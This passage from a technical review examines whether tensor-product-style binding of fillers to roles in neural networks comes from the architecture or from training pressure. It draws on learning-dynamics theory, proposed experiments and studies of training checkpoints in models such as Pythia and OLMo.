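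| Withheld pairs (variance explained) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Successful edits | not testable | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

The two networks learned the task at the same pace and are indistinguishable at step 10,000. But Network 1 had nearly all its structure before training began, which favours a bottom-up explanation. In Network 2, the structure grew as accuracy improved, which favours a top-down one.

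Even this conclusion about Network 1 needs another training run to test it. A simplified recurrent network encodes each letter's distance from the end of the list by default, and reversal needs the same roles. Copying is a better test because it favours counting from the start. If Network 1 learned to copy and kept its right-to-left roles, the architecture would explain both the additive structure and the roles. If it stayed additive but switched to left-to-right roles, the mixed explanation would be better. The second outcome seems more likely for real recurrent networks, since those that McCoy and colleagues trained to copy digits used mostly left-to-right roles.

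### Lazy and rich learning

Theorists make this contrast more precise by distinguishing *lazy* from *rich* learning. In lazy learning, a network's internal features stay close to their initial state, and many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in its output. In rich learning, training changes the features substantially.

One way to switch between the two is to multiply the network's output by a constant. If the constant is 30, raising the final output by 3 requires the value before multiplication to rise by only 0.1, so the weights hardly have to move. If the constant is 0.1, that value has to rise by 30, so the weights must change a great deal. Simon and colleagues reproduced a 2019 experiment of this kind, in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. With a constant of 0.1, the 200 units' weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three.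 With a constant of 30, the error also fell, but the weights stayed almost where they had started.

Lazy learning can test the bottom-up explanation. If a lazy network learns to reverse lists and its encodings fit a TPR closely, they must have fitted nearly as well at initialisation, because lazy training barely changes them. A researcher could train the same network on the same lists with several output constants. Equally good fits throughout would suggest that the architecture and starting weights supply the structure, whereas fits that improve as learning becomes richer would suggest that training builds it. Variance explained could miss what a lazy network has learned, because the changes may be too small to affect that score, so the researcher would also need the decoder-based measurements.

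Researchers have already tried this on a task that resembles symbolic reasoning, deciding whether two items are the same or different. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports that rich networks learned the abstract relation and could apply it to new symbols, while lazy networks relied on statistical associations and needed far more training data.

Rich learning means that training changed the features. The task, the data or some bias of gradient descent could have caused the change, so rich learning is not the same as top-down pressure.

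### What deep linear networks learn first

Mathematicians can calculate the whole training trajectory of a *deep linear network*, which has several layers of weights but no non-linear steps. With two layers, its output is y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ acts as the encoder and W₂ as the decoder. Two matrices in a row can't compute anything a single matrix couldn't, but they learn differently because the effect of changing one depends on the current value of the other.

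Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, broke the relation between inputs and correct outputs into independent parts called *modes*. Each mode links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output, and its strength s measures how strongly they go together. When the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights are small and suitably aligned, each mode develops independently of the others. If u is how much of a mode the network has learned, then

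τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ sets the unit of time. Growth is slow at first because u is small, then fast, and then slow again as u approaches s. The time a mode takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong modes first.

A small case shows what this could mean for fillers and roles. Suppose that one input signals that the letter A is in first position and another that A is in second position. The two inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The correct outputs are:

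- first output = 2.5 × first input + 1.5 × second input
- second output = 1.5 × first input + 2.5 × second input

The sum of the two inputs says how much A there is, and the difference between them says where it is. The sum is a mode of strength 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, and the difference is a mode of strength 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. If τ is 1 and both modes start at 0.001, the equation gives this progress:

| Time | "Is A present?" (strength 4) | "Where is A?" (strength 1) |
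|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 43% | 1% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

At time 2 the encoding is close to a bag of words, although the task requires order. This is a small example of the mixed prediction. The encoding is additive throughout because the hidden vector of a linear network is always a sum of contributions from its inputs. The network learns the roles later because, in this task, an input's position is less strongly related to the output than its presence.

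Saxe and colleagues found that their equation also approximated the learning curves of linear networks that started from small random weights, and of a non-linear network on the same task. They warned that the match with the non-linear network probably depended on the problem.

The order can disappear if the starting weights change, even if the architecture, task and data stay the same. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved the equations for networks in which one layer starts with larger weights than the other, with λ measuring the imbalance. At λ = 0, learning is rich and the modes appear one after another, as in the table. When the imbalance is very large in either direction, learning is lazy and every mode follows the same curve, 1 − e^(−|λ|t/τ), which doesn't depend on s. The network would then learn where A is at the same rate as it learned that A is present.

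The imbalance also determines which layer learns the task's structure. Dominé and colleagues trained linear networks to match living things with their features. When the two layers were balanced, both came to reflect the groupings among the living things. When one layer started out much larger, it remained largely unrelated to the task, and the smaller layer took on the structure. A researcher who examined only the encoder could therefore find strong evidence of top-down pressure in one network and none in another that had learned the same thing.

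A network can also switch from one kind of learning to the other within a single training run. Dominé and colleagues found that some combinations of shape and starting weights produce a lazy phase followed by a delayed rich one. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) describes a simpler model that first fits its training data but generalises badly, then moves quickly to a sparser solution that generalises. Checkpoints from such a network would seem to support a bottom-up explanation early in training and a top-down one later.

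None of this theory yet predicts when a transformer should develop a TPR. The solutions of Dominé and colleagues exclude networks with a bottleneck hidden layer, and the single vector in the list networks is such a bottleneck. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) lists rich learning from small random batches of data, the usual way to train, as not yet understood even in linear networks. For networks that are non-linear in both their data and their parameters, Simon and colleagues find many solvable models of particular effects but no unified framework. The theory is therefore most useful here for showing which features of a training trajectory depend on things other than architecture and task.

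### Why watching is not enough

Additivity can rise before whole-list accuracy even if the task causes it, because whole-list accuracy is a late sign of learning. If a network gets each letter right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole list of six letters right only 0.7⁶ ≈ 12% of the time. At 50% per letter, that falls to less than 2%. By the time it reaches even 50% per letter, the training signal has already been shaping the encoder for a while. Training error or accuracy per letter better indicates when learning began.

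An average can also hide the sequence. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which the overall error curve was smooth, and sudden improvements on particular skills appeared only when researchers separated the examples by type. Similarly, if ten networks each develop roles abruptly but at different times, the average across them rises gradually, even though no single network changed that way.

Even if we observed perfectly the order in which additivity and roles appear, that would not show that one causes the other. Additivity might come first because roles depend on it, because a third change produces both at different speeds, or because its mode is stronger. In the linear example, the network could learn where A is without first learning that A is present, but it learns presence first only because that mode is stronger.

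Architecture and task are also entangled in every step of training. For the two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs, Saxe and colleagues give the change in the encoder as

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)

where Σ holds the correct relation between inputs and outputs. The bracket is the remaining error, which is the task's contribution. But it reaches the encoder only after multiplication by W₂ᵀ, the decoder's weights turned around. If those weights are zero, the encoder receives no signal, whatever the task. Top-down pressure therefore always arrives in a form that the architecture has shaped, and no amount of watching will reveal it in a pure state.

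Measurement methods can introduce structure themselves. A researcher would have to train a new decoder to read the full-stop vectors at each checkpoint of a language model. A rising score might then mean that the model's encoding is becoming more orderly, or that it is becoming easier for this type of decoder to learn. As the full-stop results showed, a new decoder can also favour tidier vectors than the ones it learned from. Biderman and colleagues note that two popular interpretation methods, sparse autoencoders and maps of which inputs matter most, produce plausible results even on networks with random weights. For any TPR trajectory, the researcher should therefore run the whole procedure on an untrained network and a random lookup table as well, giving each decoder the same design and amount of training.

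Finally, there may be too few checkpoints. In the linear example, saving the network only at times 0 and 5 would show both modes absent and then both present, but not that one appeared long before the other. Changes can also be brief compared with the plateaus between them, and many happen early. It makes sense to save checkpoints often at the start and less often later, then retrain from the last checkpoint before any sudden change, saving more often.

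### Changing the training itself

Stronger evidence comes from changing one part of the process and seeing how the rest responds. Biderman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers changed when syntactic structure appeared inside a language model, confirming that this structure led to a later gain in grammatical ability. Five experiments of this type could help separate the explanations for TPRs.

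The simplest experiment is to train a decoder on a frozen random encoder. McCoy and colleagues did this with two artificial encoders, and it would be easy to repeat with an ordinary recurrent network, perceptron or bottleneck transformer. Because the encoder never changes, the task can't affect it. If the decoder learns to reverse lists and the encodings fit a TPR and pass the withheld-pair test, the architecture and starting weights are enough to produce the structure. If the decoder learns the task from encodings that don't fit a TPR, reversal doesn't require one, and something in the encoder's usual training must produce the TPR. A failure to learn is less informative, because the random encoding may contain the order of the letters too weakly for the decoder to use. Failure would still count against the idea that a usable TPR is there from the start.

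The opposite experiment freezes the decoder from a trained network and trains a new, randomly initialized encoder to work with it. If encoders of several architectures all arrive at the roles that the old decoder used, then how a representation is read determines its roles. This result would be unsurprising, because the new encoder can succeed only by producing vectors that the old decoder can read. A stricter test starts with a decoder that has learned to read a random lookup table, which has no reusable parts. If an ordinary encoder learns to reproduce the table, its architecture has little preference for systematic binding. If it learns slowly, makes many errors, or succeeds only on pairs that follow a regular pattern, the architecture makes an unsystematic code harder to learn, which is evidence of bottom-up pressure. Before drawing that conclusion, the researcher should check that the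 same encoder has no such trouble with a decoder trained on a true TPR.

A third experiment switches the task midway. A network first learns to sort, which leaves it with only a rough record of order. The researcher then trains three networks from that same checkpoint. One continues to sort, one learns to reverse and one learns to copy. They start with identical weights, so only the difference in task can make them diverge. If the reversing network develops right-to-left roles and the copying network develops left-to-right roles, each in step with accuracy, the task is responsible for the roles. If both instead strengthen the traces of order left from sorting, the roles come from something earlier than the new task. Additivity could stay high in all three, which would fit the mixed explanation.

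The speed of the change is harder to interpret, because new roles might develop slowly due to the weights left over from sorting rather than a preference of the architecture. In the linear networks of Dominé and colleagues, a balanced network learning the opposite of an earlier association can get stuck near a point where the training signal almost vanishes, while an unbalanced one escapes. Comparing the switched copies with networks that learned reversal from the start would help show whether the leftover weights cause the delay.

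The fourth experiment introduces a new token late in training, in only one position. Suppose a network has learned to reverse lists made from the letters A to Y. Training then continues with some lists that begin with Z, but Z never appears in any other position. The network is then tested on a list with Z in third position. Unlike in the withheld-pair test, this pair of letter and position is absent from the network's own training data.

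If training shapes each pair separately, as in the word2vec thought experiment, the network should encode Z badly in third position even though it encodes Z well in first position. If the network applies the same role to any filler, it should encode Z correctly the first time Z appears in third position. When the output is wrong, researchers can check whether the encoder or the decoder is at fault by using a TPR fitted to the pairs seen in training to predict the correct encoding, then giving that encoding to the decoder. If the output is now correct, the encoder was at fault. If it is still wrong, the decoder had not learned to decode Z in that position.

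Success alone would not support the architecture explanation, because earlier training may have built the reusable roles. Dominé and colleagues added a new feature to their linear networks and taught it for a single item. The networks extended it sensibly to related items if the encoder had already taken on the task's structure, but not if the encoder had stayed in the lazy regime. Varying when the new token is introduced could therefore help separate the explanations. If Z transfers to other positions equally well whether it is introduced at step 100 or step 10,000, the architecture probably provides the reuse. If it transfers only when introduced late, the network had to learn to reuse its parts.

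The last experiment repeats the measurements on a language model that isn't a transformer, such as the state-space model Mamba, trained on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenization and objective. If the transformer developed TPR structure but the other model never did, the architecture would be a necessary part of the explanation. If both developed it, attention wouldn't be necessary, but any cause the models share could still explain the structure. The two models will probably learn at different speeds, so it would be better to compare them when they predict text equally well than after the same number of steps. If a difference at equal steps disappeared at equal error, it would show only that one model learns faster.

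## What have studies of training checkpoints found?

Nobody appears to have fitted TPRs to a series of checkpoints from the same network. In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues left the question of how the structure develops to future work, and a limited literature search found no later study of it. Lee and colleagues fitted their TPR probe only to the fully trained OthelloGPT.

The nearest evidence comes from studies that tracked related properties during training, such as a network's ability to look up a variable, the vectors it uses to find a fact, or single features. In most of these studies, binding is absent early in training and appears when the network becomes competent at the task, or somewhat before. The main exception is networks trained on narrow data, which can learn a task almost perfectly long before any sign of binding appears.

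### The closest thing to a TPR fit

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied how language models find a fact that the prompt has just stated. The prompt lists some facts, such as *Alice eats the apple* and *Bob eats the pear*, and then asks what Bob eats. Zhou's hypothesis is that the vector at the end of the prompt is approximately a sum of two parts:

h = c + aₚ

Here c depends on the list, while aₚ depends only on the position p of the fact being asked about, so the same vectors a₁, a₂, … must apply to every list.

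Reversing the order of the facts provides a test. When Alice's fact comes first, changing the question from Alice to Bob should move the vector by a₂ − a₁. When Bob's fact comes first, the same change should move it by a₁ − a₂, giving the two movements a cosine similarity of −1. If the vector encoded the name in the question instead, the order of the facts wouldn't matter, and the similarity would be +1.

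Zhou ran this test on ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, six of which are shown in the table. The accuracies are for lists of four facts, where guessing would give 25%. The last column shows the share of the variation between questions that the vectors a₁ to a₄ explain at the best layer.

| Training tokens | Correct answers | Similarity after reversing the facts | Variance explained by order of mention |
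|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1% | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 17 billion | 25% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 42 billion | 50% | −0.61 | 0.52 |
| 210 billion | 67% | −0.74 | 0.74 |
| 839 billion | 86% | −0.56 | 0.62 |
| Released model | 92% | −0.78 | 0.71 |

After 5 billion tokens of training, the vectors behaved as if they encoded the name. By 42 billion, they mostly encoded order of mention, although the model still got half the answers wrong. The additive code therefore developed before the model could answer reliably.

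Edits started to work even later in training. Zhou averaged the difference a₂ − a₁ over some lists and added it to the vector for a new list, to see whether the model would answer from the second fact instead of the first. At 17 billion tokens, these edits gave the intended answer 16% of the time, the same as adding a random vector. Even the model's own vector for the other question had almost no effect, so later layers weren't yet using the vector at that layer to choose an answer. At 210 billion tokens, the edits succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 9% for random vectors.

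Top-down pressure could have produced this structure even though it appears before the model can use it to answer these questions. A language model learns to predict all kinds of text, and a record of order could have helped with other predictions first. The code was completely absent at 5 billion tokens, which does not support the idea that the architecture supplies it from the start.

Zhou's formula is additive and reuses the same position vectors for every list, but it has no product of fillers and roles. The vector aₚ works more like a pointer to a position than a record of what is there. The study therefore shows when a model learned something resembling roles, but not when it learned to bind fillers to them.

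### What public checkpoints allow

Studies like Zhou's depend on developers publishing checkpoints as well as finished models. Two of the seven language models with close TPR fits, Pythia-12b and OLMo-2-13B, belong to families with public checkpoints, so researchers could repeat those fits on earlier checkpoints without retraining the models.

What these studies could detect depends on when the checkpoints begin and how far apart they are. Pythia has 154 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also used checkpoints from step 0 for GPT-2 and OLMo 3, so those models can be examined before any training. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B are about 4 billion tokens apart, and those of Apertus-8B, another open model, are about 210 billion apart. If Apertus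 switched from names to order of mention as early as OLMo-2-7B did, its first checkpoint would come too late to show the switch.

Leaving out early checkpoints can also change the results of an analysis in less obvious ways. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) looked for features shared across the checkpoints of Pythia-1B and found that 24.1% of them were strong early in training and then faded. When the analysis of the same model left out all checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% had this pattern, because the method no longer picked out features that mattered mainly near the start.

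Public checkpoints also come from finished training runs. The models within a family differ mainly in size, so comparing them can't separate the effects of architecture from those of task.

### Learning to look up variables

In small networks, researchers can follow the development of one skill from beginning to end. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters to read 17-line programs. Each line except the last sets a variable equal to a digit or to another variable, and the last line names the variable whose value the model must give. If a program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the last line names z, the answer is 8. The chains have up to four steps, and other lines form chains that don't affect the answer.

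The network went through three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | answers with a digit, but without any method for choosing it |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | mostly gives the digit from the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | above 99% | follows the chain of variables |

The shortcut in the middle phase worked because long chains usually started near the top of a program. It let the network get more than half the answers right without binding variables to values, so a rise in task accuracy doesn't imply that binding has begun.

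Wu and colleagues used activation patching at successive checkpoints to find out when the mechanism began to work. They copied a vector from a version of the program with a different starting digit and checked whether the answer changed to that digit. For one-step programs, copying vectors along the chain had a high success rate by step 60,000. For longer chains, it began to work later and had weaker effects. The mechanism developed alongside the accuracy that depended on it, which fits top-down pressure, although they only observed training and did not manipulate it.

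The network kept the shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, patching the shortcut's route succeeded more than 80% of the time throughout training. Fitting a single tensor product representation (TPR) to the finished network would therefore mean fitting a mixture of two methods, which might make the fit worse even if one of them used perfect role-filler pairs.

In the finished network, Wu and colleagues found separate groups of directions for digits and for variable names. Swapping only the digit directions between programs had the intended effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time. Plots of these directions at three checkpoints show the digits and names separating into clearer clusters as training went on. These results suggest an additive code. But each line has its own vector, which holds one name and one value, so the network can pair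 them by storing them together. It has less need to bind several pairs within one vector, the way a TPR does.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why networks learn shortcuts first. Frequent local patterns dominate the training signal early in training, leaving little for long-range dependencies until a sudden transition.

Binding may also spread unevenly from one variable to another. *Assign and Add* (2026) examined a small transformer that added the values of variables. For part of its training, the network gave much less attention to the variable b than to others and failed completely when b was the right-hand term, before later closing this gap. Such a gap would be surprising if the network had learned one rule for all variables at once. The same study proves that, in a simplified model that can already add plain numbers, a single suitable step of gradient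 descent on problems with one variable can create the attention pattern that looks up the variable's value. In that case, the part of the network that uses the value exists first, and the training signal passing back through it produces the binding.

### Bindings that a probe can read before the model answers correctly

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested binding in Pythia and OLMo 2. In each prompt, they paired several names with words, added distracting text, and then asked which word belonged to one of the names. In one set of 400 questions for Pythia-1.4B, each prompt had six pairs, so guessing among the six words would be right 17% of the time.

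| Training step | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on questions the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 23% |
| 8,000 | 20% | 23% |
| 32,000 | 24% | 51% |
| 143,000 | 32% | 83% |

A probe could read the correct pairing from the model's vectors far more often than the model gave the correct answer. This suggests that the structure came first, but Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against concluding that the model's output didn't depend on it. In a separate test, they gave one decoder the model's last vector and another only the model's scores for the 25 possible words. On the finished model's errors, they detected no advantage for the decoder with the full vector. The two decoders' accuracies were only 14% and 18% when the prompts used new wording. The probe's success may therefore depend partly on familiar phrasing, and none of these tests establishes whether the pairings have the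 form of a TPR.

They also tried to repair wrong answers by pushing a vector towards a particular word. At step 8,000, pushing towards the correct word repaired 80% of the errors, while pushing towards the word the probe had read repaired only 19%. By the last checkpoint, the figures were 89% and 64%. The later layers could therefore respond to the right word before a probe could reliably find it. This fits the idea that a working readout comes first and then shapes the encoding, although pushing towards a word may simply make the model more likely to produce it. In Pythia-6.9B, pushing towards the correct word early in training repaired fewer of the errors, 46%.

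The probe's accuracy also depended on model size. It rose during training in the Pythia models with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but stayed near chance in those with 160 million and 410 million. The transformer design alone was evidently not enough to make the pairings readable to the probe.

Park saw a similar order in the small transformers trained on questions about cities. In a network that learned about angles, a probe for the cities' coordinates began to improve a little before the answers did. The arrangement of the vectors was nearly fixed after the first 15% of training, but accuracy kept rising. Since the arrangement differed between tasks, the task must have influenced it early, when the network was still answering badly.

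### Single features, induction heads and grammar

Other studies have followed thousands of features at once. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained *crosscoders* on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints together. For a given input, each feature has a single activation shared by all checkpoints, but it has a separate vector at each one. The length of that vector indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

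Some features were already present in the randomly initialized network. They dropped and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before then, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which.

Features that persisted through step 1,000 also changed direction, ending up nearly orthogonal to their old directions. A TPR could survive this change. If all the directions rotated together, the matrix W in the TPR formula could absorb the rotation, and the fit would be just as good before and after. To find out, a researcher would have to fit the TPR separately at each checkpoint.

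The order in which some features appeared bears more directly on binding. *Previous-token features* respond to the token just before the current one. *Induction features* help a model continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting B after A B … A. Attention components called *induction heads* do this by finding an earlier token that followed A, which requires other heads to have recorded the previous token at each position. Catherine Olsson and colleagues described this dependence in 2022. In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues found that previous-token features arose at around steps 1,000 to 5,000 and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

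In the sequence A B, once a previous-token head has copied information about A to B's position, the vector there contains two fillers, B in the role of current token and A in the role of previous token. This is a small example of role-filler structure, and it develops before induction, which depends on it. But the evidence concerns particular features and heads, and doesn't show that A's contribution as the current token is systematically related to its contribution as the previous token. A lookup table with separate entries for "A is here" and "A was just before" would support induction equally well.

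Crosscoders are also limited as evidence about TPRs because they describe every checkpoint's vectors as a sum of features, which assumes additivity instead of testing it. They could show when a feature for *cats* as subject appears, but a researcher would still have to check whether that feature's direction can be predicted from other features for *cats* and for subjects.

Features can keep developing after performance levels off. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM and found that detectors for specific tokens gave way to detectors for whole grammatical categories, even after accuracy on grammatical tests had stopped improving. If systematic binding developed in the same way, a researcher who stopped measuring when accuracy levelled off would miss part of that development.

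The earlier study *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) followed masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words, through training. The models' attention first came to link grammatically related words, and did so suddenly. This linking then levelled off while the training error kept falling, and the models' grammatical ability improved in a second stage. The researchers also manipulated this attention structure during training, which confirmed that it led to the later gain in grammar. Since attention weights can act as roles, the sudden rise might also mark the arrival of grammatical roles in the models' vectors, but attention patterns alone don't show how the vectors combine words with those roles.

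### Changing the data and the architecture

In the most relevant manipulation so far, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch and varied both the data and the architecture (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*). Each problem shows one example of a pattern, and the network must complete a second one with different letters. After K P K (ABA), the network should continue R T with R, and after K P P (ABB), it should continue R T with T.

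To test whether a network represents the pattern separately from the tokens, Li and Webb averaged its vectors at the third token over many ABA examples, and separately over many ABB examples. In a new ABA example, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average. They made the opposite change in new ABB examples. The *flip rate* is how often the network then answered according to the other pattern.

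They measured the flip rate when each transformer first reached 95% accuracy:

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 different tokens, 2 patterns | 0% |
| 100 tokens, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 tokens, 10 patterns | 95% |
| 500 or more tokens, 2 patterns | close to 100% |

Networks trained on varied data already had the abstract code when they became accurate. Networks trained on few tokens and patterns first learned a solution based on simple statistics of the tokens. When Li and Webb trained these networks far beyond that point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. The networks were already answering well by then, so the need for correct answers does not obviously explain the change. Gradient descent may favour the abstract solution for other reasons, though the small remaining error could also have driven the change.

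Another of their experiments comes close to withholding filler-role pairs from a network's own training. They restricted some tokens to the A role and others to the B role during training, then swapped the roles at test time. With 100 tokens and two patterns, networks trained entirely on restricted tokens did well on new problems that kept the usual roles but failed the swapped test. Networks with larger vocabularies passed at every level of restriction. So a network's ability to use a token in a role it had never seen that token fill depended on how varied the rest of the data was. This suggests that in the puzzle of *hedgehog* as an object, the variety of the other words may matter as well as the missing pair.

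Two 2026 studies found that training data influenced which method a network used. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, models compared entities, for example countries by area. Early in training they judged by how common a name was, and controlled experiments showed that this shortcut resulted from the uneven frequency of names in the training text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, training a text model further on images shifted its binding from a method based on position to one based on the identity of the items, which also worked better on unfamiliar inputs.

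Changing the architecture had much less effect. Li and Webb removed three features of the transformer that seemed likely to help with symbols. One version used different weights at every position, another used the same matrix for queries, keys and values, and a third replaced the dot product in attention with a small network. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the first two had flip rates of 100%, like the standard transformer, and the third averaged about 90%. Multi-layer perceptrons, which have no attention, developed the same signs of an abstract code, and their flip rates fell in the same way when tokens were restricted to one role. Li and Webb conclude that the diversity of the data, rather than the architecture, is the main cause.

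The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion for TPRs. The flip rate concerns a single choice between two patterns, so one direction in the vector would be enough for a perfect score, whereas a TPR has to combine many fillers with many roles. Li and Webb also compared the architectures at the end of training and with a very large vocabulary, where the standard transformer had already reached 100%. An architecture that made the abstract code easier to learn could have developed it earlier, or from less varied data, and still had the same final score.
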